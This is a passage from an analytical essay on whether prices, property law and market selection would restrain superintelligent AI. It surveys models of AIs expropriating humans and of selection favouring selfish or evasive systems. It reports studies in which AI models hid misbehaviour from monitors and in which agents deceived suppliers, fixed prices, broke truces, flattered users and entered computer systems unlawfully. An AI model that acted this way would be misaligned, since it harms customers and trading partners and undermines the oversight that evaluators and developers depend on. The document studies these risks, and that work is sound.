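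Breaking treaties hurt the United States because other Native nations, which were possible future victims, came to distrust it. The settlers did not conclude that the government would take their farms next, so Americans could break treaties with one group while keeping property fairly secure among themselves. AIs might similarly respect each other's property but not people's, and once they had taken everything from people, no other human groups would remain to distrust them.

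Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which conquerors clearly gained by taking everything. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had much simpler tools than the British who arrived around 1800. He argues that the British found no authorities to negotiate with. The British killed many Tasmanians in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that AIs are most likely to expropriate people if a powerful and clearly separate AI society suddenly meets human society. He expects more restraint if AIs develop gradually inside organisations that mix humans and AIs.

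Gradual contact did not save the Cherokee's land, however. An example in Salib and Goldstein suggests that business ties matter more. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to those it imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. This persecution frightened other owners because the victims owed them money. AIs, however, would owe money to humans living on rent and dividends, so seizing the humans' property would cancel the AIs' debt.

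### When AIs hold most of the force

Assadi's argument depends on AI judges, police and soldiers still enforcing humans' claims, each because it expects the others to do so. Under this argument, people would not need to be able to defend themselves, just as Alaska does not need to be able to defeat the other states. If most of these AIs expected the others to ignore humans' claims, the law might have no effect even if it were never repealed.

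Salib and Goldstein discuss whether law matters at all. Realists in international relations hold that states follow international law only as far as they want to, because no world government can force them. Salib and Goldstein answer that people inside a country are in a different position. A single judge is unlikely to ignore a statute, and changing the law takes so much time and effort that a sudden change in a crisis is unlikely. Both points are persuasive about human institutions but weaker for superintelligences, which might propose, discuss and adopt a new rule within minutes.

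AIs might also keep order among themselves without human law. Salib and Goldstein cite the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that neighbours in close-knit communities often settle disputes through reputation and informal norms. Those neighbours deal with each other repeatedly, and Salib and Goldstein think a large economy of strangers needs formal law. If a few AIs did most of the business, however, reputation might be enough for them. They could then let human law lapse without risking their own dealings.

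### Losing property lawfully

AIs might never need to break the law, because a legislature or court under their influence could change it. Hanson grants that many immigrants could vote to overturn the law that natives depend on. Citizens could deny AIs the vote, but AIs with enough money might still influence elections.

Losing the vote would not necessarily ruin human owners. Non-citizens in the United States can't vote in many elections, and foreign companies can't vote at all. As Salib and Goldstein observe, few governments tax either group so heavily that its property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. But idle human owners would not bring an AI-run state comparable benefits, and taxing them heavily would discourage little production.

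A tax could also take human property without singling people out. Suppose a family earns $500 a year from a field, while an AI could earn $1,000 from it. If the state introduces an annual tax of $900 on every such field, the AI can pay the tax and keep $100, but the family has to sell. The family loses the field without the seizure that Assadi expects AIs to avoid. Because the law treats all owners alike, only AIs that expected to become less productive would have a reason to object.

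People could also lose their property through bad deals. Suppose a family trades all its wealth once a year with parties that understand the market better, and loses 5% of it each time. After 20 years it has 36% left, even though nobody has broken a contract. Salib and Goldstein mention that most US states let children cancel their contracts, because children may agree to foolish bargains. A similar rule could protect adults who deal with a superintelligence, although it would make AIs less willing to trade with them. People could avoid some of these losses by holding a broad range of shares and seldom trading, but somebody would still have to vote on mergers and notice fraud.

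### Whether owners would keep any influence

Supporters and critics of property rights disagree about how much people would gain from owning capital. Hanson expects human "retirement income" to buy a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world. Assadi similarly imagines people living on their investments while AIs do all the work. Both describe people having wealth rather than control over what happens.

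Shareholders have some power because they can vote and dismiss managers. To use that power well, they have to know what the managers are doing, which may be impossible if AIs work too fast for people to oversee. They also need someone better to appoint, and if every capable manager were an AI, they would have to replace one AI with another. Human shareholders might do better if AIs owned the same kind of shares, because those AIs would also want the managers to pay dividends. This shared ownership would protect people's income as long as companies treated all shareholders alike, but it would give people influence only where their votes could change the result.

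Giving AIs rights is meant to protect people, but it would also reduce what people own. Assadi told Filan that people could still own land, the companies that make AIs, and businesses that supply data or computing power, but they would no longer own the AIs. Suppose AI labour earns 80% of all income, and land and other capital earn 20%. If people own everything, including the AIs, they receive all the income. If the AIs own themselves and keep their wages, people start with 20%, and that share will fall if AIs save and buy capital.

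Assadi suggested to Filan that an AI's maker might keep a stake of less than 100% in the AI's earnings, or that AIs might hand over their wages voluntarily because developers had trained them to. Filan objected that developers who can do that can probably train AIs to do anything they want, so people would hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi replied that he expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align but thinks later ones' values may drift. Property law would then have to protect people from systems that no longer wanted to serve them.

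People would therefore have to decide how much income and control to give up by granting AIs rights while AIs were still cooperative, in exchange for protection people might need later. If AIs stayed loyal, people would have given up that income and control for protection they didn't need. Otherwise, human owners would depend on AIs more powerful than themselves to keep enforcing the bargain.

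## What competition between AIs selects for

Prices, punishment and property law act on an AI whose goal stays the same. But developers keep making new AI systems, and customers keep choosing between them. Systems that earn more, or copy themselves more, become more common, a process called market selection. Over many generations, this might change the typical AI's goals.

### Why helpful systems might win

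Customers can stop using a system that lies to them or loses their money. Its developer then has less to spend on the next version, while the developers of reliable systems can expand. If this went on for decades, and developers corrected each fault that customers complained about, the surviving systems might consistently treat people well.

The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this idea with an evolutionary model and finds that dependence isn't enough. In the model, an AI that helps people uses resources it could have used to copy itself. If people then become richer and support all AIs equally, the AIs that didn't help gain just as much. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support to the helpful AIs.

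Copies of one AI share code and computers, so a single fault can stop them all. In the model, people may then restart the AIs that served them well. Suppose a selfish AI doubles its number of copies each year, while a helpful one increases its number by 60%. After four years, the selfish AI has 16 times as many copies as at the start, and the helpful one has about 6.6 times as many. Then a fault stops both, and people restart 80% of the helpful copies but only 5% of the selfish ones. The helpful AI now has about 5.2 times its starting number of copies, and the selfish one has 0.8 times its starting number.

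The helpful AI loses this advantage if people can't tell the two apart and restart 80% of both, or if the selfish AI learns to restart itself. Lo and Zhao find a minimum accuracy in telling them apart, below which selection favours no helpfulness, and a level of self-repair above which even perfect accuracy doesn't help. People may also stop checking, because it takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little for humans to survive.

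### Wages and the incentive to align

Assadi thinks giving AIs wages would make alignment profitable. When an AI owns what it earns, its developer can recover the cost of training only if the AI chooses to hand over some of its pay. Suppose an AI costs $1 billion to train and will earn $3 billion. The developer gains $2 billion if the AI hands over everything and loses $1 billion if it keeps everything. The developer would therefore spend heavily on alignment and avoid building an AI that nobody knew how to align.

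Filan objected that if AIs without rights might revolt, developers already have a strong reason to align them. Assadi replied that a revolt would harm everyone, so a developer would bear only a small part of the risk it created. He recalled that in the Virginia legislature's debate after Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831, somebody compared slavery to tiger farming, which may profit the farmer but endangers the neighbours. If AIs earned wages, each developer would gain directly from aligning its own AI.

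However, this gives developers a reason to build AIs that pay them, whether or not those AIs care about people. An AI could pay its developer generously and still harm everyone else. Even the paperclip machine would pay its developer if the developer spent the money on running more copies of it.

Paying AIs wages could also favour those that give away as little as possible. Suppose two AIs each earn 20% a year on their wealth, and one gives half of its earnings to its developer. After 20 years, that AI has almost 7 times its original wealth, while the one that kept everything has 38 times. The second AI can buy far more computing power and, unless the law limits copying, run more copies of itself. Developers would stop building AIs that keep everything, but those that already existed would not need a developer's money to spread.

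### Rewarded behaviour and values

Customers can reward only what a system does. Suppose one AI accountant wants to help its clients and another wants paperclips. Honest work earns each of them $100 a day, while a fraud would bring in $1,000 once and then get the accountant dismissed, so even the paperclip accountant works honestly. A client who at first thinks an accountant is equally likely to be either kind should still think so after 1,000 honest days, because both kinds would have produced the same record. But if each accountant then found a fraud that nobody could trace, only the paperclip accountant would commit it.

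Competition removes AI systems that cheat clumsily or too early. The survivors may include both systems that want to help and systems patient enough to wait until cheating is safe, and we can't tell them apart by their sales figures.

Developers face the same problem in training, because they too reward behaviour. Hadfield and Koh point out that although AI agents are built to optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." In one case they cite, training a language model to put security flaws into code also led it to suggest that a user hire an assassin to deal with trouble in a marriage. Such side effects might also be good. Training an AI to keep honest accounts might make it more honest in general, for example, but developers would still need a way to check that it had.

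Harsher punishment doesn't always help. Suppose an AI loses 20 units of growth by serving people honestly, or 30 by avoiding evaluation altogether. Evaluators punish 60% of openly selfish systems, but also punish 10% of honest ones by mistake. The table shows the average growth lost under each strategy, including losses from punishment.

| Penalty | Honest service | Open selfishness | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
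| 20 | 22 | 12 | 30 |
| 60 | 26 | 36 | 30 |
| 200 | 40 | 120 | 30 |

With these invented figures, selection favours open selfishness when the penalty is 20, honest service when it is 60 and evasion when it is 200. Lo and Zhao reach the same conclusion in their model, where real compliance wins only within a middle range of penalties. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

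### Machines that make machines

AIs that help to produce other AIs raise a further problem. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy with machines, electricity and a consumption good for people. People own a fixed supply of electricity, which machines use to produce new machines or consumption goods. Each machine lasts one period, so the economy has to keep replacing them.

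Suppose the economy has 100 units of electricity and M machines, and its total output is

900 × M / (M + 100).

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 100 | 350 |
| 200 | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| 400 | 720 | 400 | 320 |
| 800 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

People do best with 200 machines. Each machine then makes three units of output, one to replace itself and two for people. With 800 machines, each gets so little electricity that it makes only enough to replace itself.

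The AI in each machine decides how to divide the machine's output between new machines and consumption goods. Ely and Szentes describe its code by a number, h, the number of copies of itself the machine makes before it starts making consumption goods. People are best off when h is 1. New machines inherit the code of the machine that made them. People can't rewrite the code, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it.

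A market equilibrium is a set of prices at which firms make as much profit as they can and buyers want exactly as much of each good as sellers offer. New firms enter whenever they can make a profit, so in equilibrium profits are zero. With 200 machines, a machine and a unit of the consumption good cost $1 each, and a unit of electricity costs $4. A firm pays $1 for its machine and $2 for half a unit of electricity. It sells one new machine for $1 and two units of the consumption good for $2, so it breaks even. Electricity owners earn $400 in total, which buys all 400 units of the consumption good.

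Suppose a copying error gives a few machines slightly different code. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if no such variant can outgrow the normal machines, which leave one copy each. A variant with an h of 1.01 makes 1.01 copies and 1.99 consumption goods, a difference that is hard to notice. If firms treat it like any other machine, it gains 1% on the normal machines each generation. Starting as one machine in 10,000, it would make up half of all machines after about 926 generations.

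### When buyers can read the code

If buyers know every machine's exact code, the market can stop the variant. Suppose buyers pay nothing for machines that make too many copies. A firm that runs the variant then earns $1.99 from consumption goods and nothing from the copies, but pays $2 for electricity, so it does better to unplug the machine. Ely and Szentes prove that prices of this kind can support a stable equilibrium that is also best for people. Transparency alone doesn't guarantee this outcome, because if the variant's copies sold for $1 like any others, the firm would have no reason to unplug the variant.

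If buyers know nothing about the code, all machines have the same price and get the same electricity, so any variant that makes extra copies will spread. The only stable equilibrium is in the table's last row, where people get nothing. No variant can spread there, because each machine has only enough electricity to make one copy. The price of electricity is zero, so its owners have no income. The economy has become a loop like von Neumann's, although nobody chose to stop serving people.

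Ely and Szentes think a third case is the most realistic. Buyers see a reading of how many copies a machine's parent made, but the reading may be too high or too low by up to a. A normal parent makes one copy, so any reading above 1 + a reveals a variant. The harshest thing the market can do is scrap every machine with such a reading. On average, a variant still leaves at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

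copies that escape, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x.

For example, suppose a is 0.1 and the likelihood of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at the limit. A variant that makes 5% too many copies is caught 12.5% of the time. It leaves 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92 copies, so it dies out. A variant that makes 1% too many is caught only 0.5% of the time. It leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005 copies, so it spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that unless the readings are perfect, some variant that makes slightly too many copies will always spread. The only stable equilibrium is again the one in which people consume nothing.

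Hadfield and Koh summarise the paper as showing that human consumption falls to zero in every stable equilibrium if buyers can't perfectly distinguish the variants from normal machines. This is correct, but with full transparency there is a stable equilibrium in which people consume as much as possible.

### How much the result proves

The proof requires errors close to the limit to be very rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1% variant 5% of the time, so it would leave only about 0.96 copies on average and die out.

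The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the decline would take. Under the harshest response, the 1% variant would need about 1,900 generations to grow from one machine in 10,000 to half of all machines. If the readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing variant would need about 184,000 generations. At one generation a day, those times are about five years and 500 years. Even then, half of the machines would be making only slightly too many copies. People would lose all their consumption only after many more errors in the same direction.

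Buyers could also keep records of readings from related machines, rather than judging each machine by a single reading as they do in the model. In the example with an error limit of 0.1, the average of 1,000 such readings would typically be off by only about 0.001, so an average of 1.01 would stand out. A regulator who tracked which machines came from which could find the variant this way and order firms to unplug it. This would be harder if the AIs could falsify the readings, which the machines in the model never do.

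### Natural selection and domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which Ely and Szentes cite, makes a broader evolutionary argument. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to produce AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because such AIs will often be the most successful. If they become more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future. Hendrycks's AIs have an advantage over humans, whereas the machines in Ely and Szentes's model never compete with people directly.

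Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) deliberately created these three conditions in an experiment with language models. People might prevent harmful selection by removing any one of the three.

Developers could reduce variation by copying software exactly. They can compare each copy with the original and reject any that differs, which would stop the copying errors in Ely and Szentes's model. But developers also create variation on purpose whenever they train a new version, and exact copying would preserve any harmful trait in the original.

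Inheritance is also partly under developers' control. Suppose the best-selling AIs flatter customers 10 percentage points more often than the average AI. If their successors inherit half of this difference, flattery rises by 5 points in a generation. If they inherit none of it, perhaps because developers train each version from scratch on different data, flattery doesn't rise. Developers who train new models on the output of successful old ones may pass the trait on without meaning to.

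In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich focus on who controls which AIs spread, and compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders can select for docility and obedience. Similarly, they argue, even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs if customers and developers want docile ones. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

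Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the feral scenario is further away than they suggest. They respond in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions when the possible damage is serious or irreversible.

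Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when an AI system has become able to evolve. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the whole system around it. A model that can't copy itself might still be part of a system that copies it automatically whenever it earns money.

Domestication works best for traits breeders can observe. An AI that wants paperclips but acts docile would pass the same tests as one that is docile, so breeders could spread it by mistake. They would need to examine its goals directly, or test it in situations where it believed misbehaving would benefit it.

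### Whether firms would reject a dangerous system

Breeders also have to be willing to give up a profitable system because it is dangerous. The economist James Miller, a self-described lover of markets, doubts that competing firms would. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he argues that the risk from superintelligence is an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction, and that it combines nearly everything that makes externalities hard to fix.

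Miller starts with a noisy bakery, whose owner can settle with a few neighbours by giving them free bread. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, it has too many victims to bargain with, but a government can limit the pollution. Pollution that affects the whole world requires governments to cooperate. Politicians have less reason to act if the harm comes much later, and action is harder still if experts also disagree about whether there will be any harm. Miller thinks the potential harm from AI is global, delayed and disputed, while the profits are large and immediate.

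Suppose releasing an AI system would earn a firm $10 billion and cause an expected $100 billion of harm worldwide, including $1 billion to the firm's owners. The owners gain by releasing it. If they hold back and a rival releases a similar system, they still bear the $1 billion of harm and earn nothing. Miller concludes that firms could keep racing even if everyone involved saw the danger and would accept much less wealth to reduce it. Workers face the same problem, because a researcher who quits is replaced by someone nearly as good.

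Customers can't easily correct this. They may stop buying from a firm whose AI gives bad advice, but a customer who avoids a dangerous AI gives up all its benefits and barely reduces the risk to the world. Firms therefore have a stronger commercial incentive to fix alignment faults that hurt the buyer than those that hurt everyone.

Pinter finds a related problem with verification, or checks that reduce an AI agent's incentive to divert computing power from its assigned work. If all firms check more, the extra useful work pushes up wages, which makes that work less profitable and gives agents more reason to divert computing power. More checking therefore doesn't always leave people better off, but in Pinter's model people can gain if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

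Miller suggests letting AI companies collude to slow the race, although he warns that they might become too powerful or even try to take over the world. A reader objected that each company would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. The reader added that governments could not agree to a ban on building nuclear weapons, despite the danger. But they did restrict private trade in plutonium, and the reader thinks they could control the most powerful AI chips similarly. Miller accepted the comparison as a reason for hope, if governments have the will to act. The reader replied that development would then move into government laboratories and probably speed up.

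## What AI agents do when placed in markets

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already write advertisements, negotiate with suppliers and set prices. They are far weaker than the machines modeled by Thompson or by Ely and Szentes, but researchers can observe how they respond when success means winning customers or making money.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon product description and wrote a sales pitch. In the other two tasks, it wrote a campaign statement from a real candidate's biography or a social media post from a news article. Another language model played 20 people with different personalities, who each compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama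 on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, the two models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The table gives the results of the second version. Each trained model competed with its untrained self, so a gain of 5.9 points means it won 55.9% of the contests. A separate model flagged deceptive messages by comparing them with their sources.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
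|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't specify a material. One post changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

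El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Llama's 14% rise in deceptive sales pitches amounts to about three more in every thousand, which is less than the variation between three checks of the untrained model (1.8% to 2.5%). The change in Qwen's social media posts is much clearer, from about 17 deceptive posts in a thousand to 48.

Deception and success did not always rise together either. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of personality. Misleading sales claims still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

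The simulated customers could not check a claim before choosing. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but they too only read the descriptions. A customer who buys the watch case and finds that it isn't silicone can return it and warn others. The experiment therefore tests the incentive to win a first sale and leaves out repeat business, which might make market selection favour honest systems.

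El and Zou also tried to train an OpenAI model in the same way. OpenAI's service rejected the election material, but the researchers found no comparable restriction on training a model for sales or social media.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer test called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each agent starts with $500 and is scored by its bank balance at the end. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Vending-Bench 2* that the agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can make deals with one another.

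Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 took the test in February 2026. Futurism reported that it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, denied having done so months later, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to competitors that desperately needed stock. According to Inc., it lied to suppliers about exclusivity, and it offered one customer a $3.50 refund but then decided not to pay it.

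Later Claude models behaved better at first, then worse. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and had largely stopped deceiving others, but also earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had returned to the old tactics. The model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. It was the only one of three models in the arena to initiate price-fixing, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

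TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* summarises the next round, in July. Opus 5 also invented quotes from rival suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products anyway. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for the Chinese model Kimi. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six arena runs.

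In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion among three newer models, but all three deceived suppliers.

| Model | Balance when alone (average of six runs) | Balance in competition (four games) | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
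| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

These results don't show how much the models earned from misconduct. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and earned less, but models also differ in business skill. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without fixing prices. To measure how much deception adds to profit, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without an effective ban on deception. The broken truces suggest that AIs seeking profit won't automatically form a lasting alliance against their customers, because each can gain by betraying the others.

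Andon Labs also tells the agents to make as much money as they can. Price-fixing in a simulation harms nobody and breaks no law, and an agent that recognises the simulation may treat it as a game.

Agents may behave differently when they are losing money. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent used, and the methods it found were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. Markets normally discipline a firm through the threat of losses, but an agent close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a fine or a bad reputation.

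### Shops with real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop with real customers. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) recounts that Claude could find suppliers, answer requests, set prices and manage stock. But the shop lost money in the first phase because Claude's mistakes added up and customers could exploit its discounts. It did better in the second phase, after the companies introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. They made these changes together, so the trial can't show which ones helped.

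By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with sales of more than $14,000 (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The AI agents running them decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The agents could not restock the machines themselves but could pay Andon Labs to do it, which is a small example of derived demand for human labour.

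Project Vend's first phase also shows that a profit-seeking agent isn't always the stronger party. The agent depended on people for deliveries, equipment and permission to operate, and customers could take advantage of it by talking it into discounts. A superintelligence would be much harder to exploit in this way.

### High prices without an agreement

Agents in the arena can discuss prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether agents that can't communicate would still keep prices high. Two agents set prices for competing firms over many periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and how much its own firm had sold. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or tell the agent that its competitor was an AI.

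The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, which here means the price at which neither firm could earn more that period by changing only its own price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion" because the algorithms produce high prices though nobody designed them to collude.

A simple example shows why high prices can last. Two sellers each earn $50 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $80 that day, but both charge less afterward and earn $30 a day each. Thompson's AI faces the same choice between taxing and taking everything. By the same formula, keeping the price high pays if the seller's discount factor is at least (80 − 50) / (80 − 30), or 0.6. Patience, which can protect people from expropriation in Thompson's model, makes them pay more here.

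Fish and colleagues found evidence that the agents reasoned in a similar way. When one agent set low prices, the other tended to do the same for several periods, with the response gradually fading. The agents wrote out their reasoning before setting a price, and some of it expressed concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its original reasoning.

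Small differences in the instructions also affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher under the first, and profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A business owner could easily write the first version without intending to overcharge anyone.

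The August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the original experiments. The result holds when the firms use different algorithms or face different demand, and the agents behave similarly in auctions. In a related finding, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents divided a market between them when they chose how much of several goods to supply.

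Greater intelligence may not bring prices down. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills started more price wars and earned less. A superintelligence might be even better at seeing that a price war would hurt it.

These experiments leave out some of the pressures in a real market, where customers can buy something else and, if entry is easy, a new seller can undercut both firms. Fish and colleagues cite evidence from outside the laboratory that firms which adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others, but this could have causes other than collusion. They consider autonomous collusion the hardest kind to regulate, and an investigator would find no secret agreement to use as evidence. A US Justice Department official has warned companies that blaming the model does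 not count as compliance.

High prices harm customers much less than expropriation would, because the agents still have to offer something people will pay for, and customers still gain from each purchase. But competition between several AIs may protect customers less than we would expect from the number of sellers.

### How far a seller can move a buyer

Galbraith and Hayek disagreed about whether sellers can create the wants they satisfy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, on how well AI can change people's minds. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic. Conversations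 in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the policies they expected to argue best, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Further practice with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from 37 to about 12.

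The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing when a persuader told them something false. This helps explain why training for sales can produce deception, since a buyer may reward a false claim as readily as a true one.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. So the AI could influence what people did with money as well as what they said they believed, although the sum was small and came from the study.

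Among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months after discussing a policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. These results suggest that a single conversation rarely creates a lasting want. But a seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays, and an AI that talks to the same customer every day could keep renewing it.

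Hackenburg and colleagues did not test persuasion of that kind, or what happens when a rival AI answers the first one's claims. Their participants were paid volunteers who talked with strangers, and opinions about policy may be easier or harder to change than tastes in food or clothes. But the experiments weaken one defence of consumer choice, that people can protect themselves by spotting a seller's falsehoods.

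### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. Within days, OpenAI restored an earlier version.

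OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a later account, OpenAI admitted that its usual checks had missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no flattery test that models had to pass before release. It has since begun to add one.

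Customers' early choices therefore favoured the flawed version. Public complaints did more to correct it, and they attracted the press. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that the fault was a big story and that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

The correction was possible because users could see the flattery in their own conversations and post examples. OpenAI also had a reputation to protect, an older model to return to, and control over which version ran. The flattering model could not stop the change. If it had instead given bad advice that seemed sensible, users would have complained much less, and OpenAI might have kept it for longer.

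### From present agents to a superintelligence

All of these systems learned from human writing. An agent that refuses to cheat may be following human norms it picked up in training, rather than calculating that honesty is more profitable. Agents' misconduct may also come from human examples, since people have written a lot about cartels and hard bargaining. Fish and colleagues do not settle what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. A paperclip machine might have no such habits, so the conduct of present agents, good or bad, does not show how it would behave.

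Present agents are also weaker than the institutions around them. A developer can replace them, a supplier can refuse to deal with them, and a court can hold their owners liable. These powers don't guarantee good behaviour. In 2026, agents under test entered real companies' computer systems even though the law prohibited it, but people could still investigate and intervene. The experiments provide little evidence about how an agent would behave if it could hide its actions or prevent anyone from switching it off.

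These simulations are most useful for testing incentives. A seller can gain from a false claim that buyers don't check, and two sellers can both gain by avoiding a price war. Neither incentive depends on the seller having human values, so a superintelligence would face both as long as it needed customers. The simulations are less useful for predicting how strongly it would respond, because the money isn't real and most of the customers and suppliers are other language models.

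Researchers could test the case for market discipline more directly by running the same agent many times and varying the chance that a supplier discovers a lie and stops trading with the agent. If opportunity cost restrains the agent, it should lie less as that chance rises. If it is equally honest when nobody could find out, something other than the market is restraining it.

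## Whether machine successors would be our descendants

If prices, law and rival AIs all failed to restrain a superintelligence, machines might end up running the world without people. Supporters of the successor view think this could still be good. They usually argue that machines will eventually replace people whatever anyone does, that the machines will be humanity's offspring, and that people should therefore accept the change.

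These claims need different kinds of support. The claim that machines will replace people is a prediction, which events could prove wrong. Whether the machines would be our offspring depends on what they inherit from us and on what "offspring" means. Whether people should accept them is a moral judgement. A person can hold one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone can be sure that machines will take over and dread it.

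### Moravec's artificial progeny

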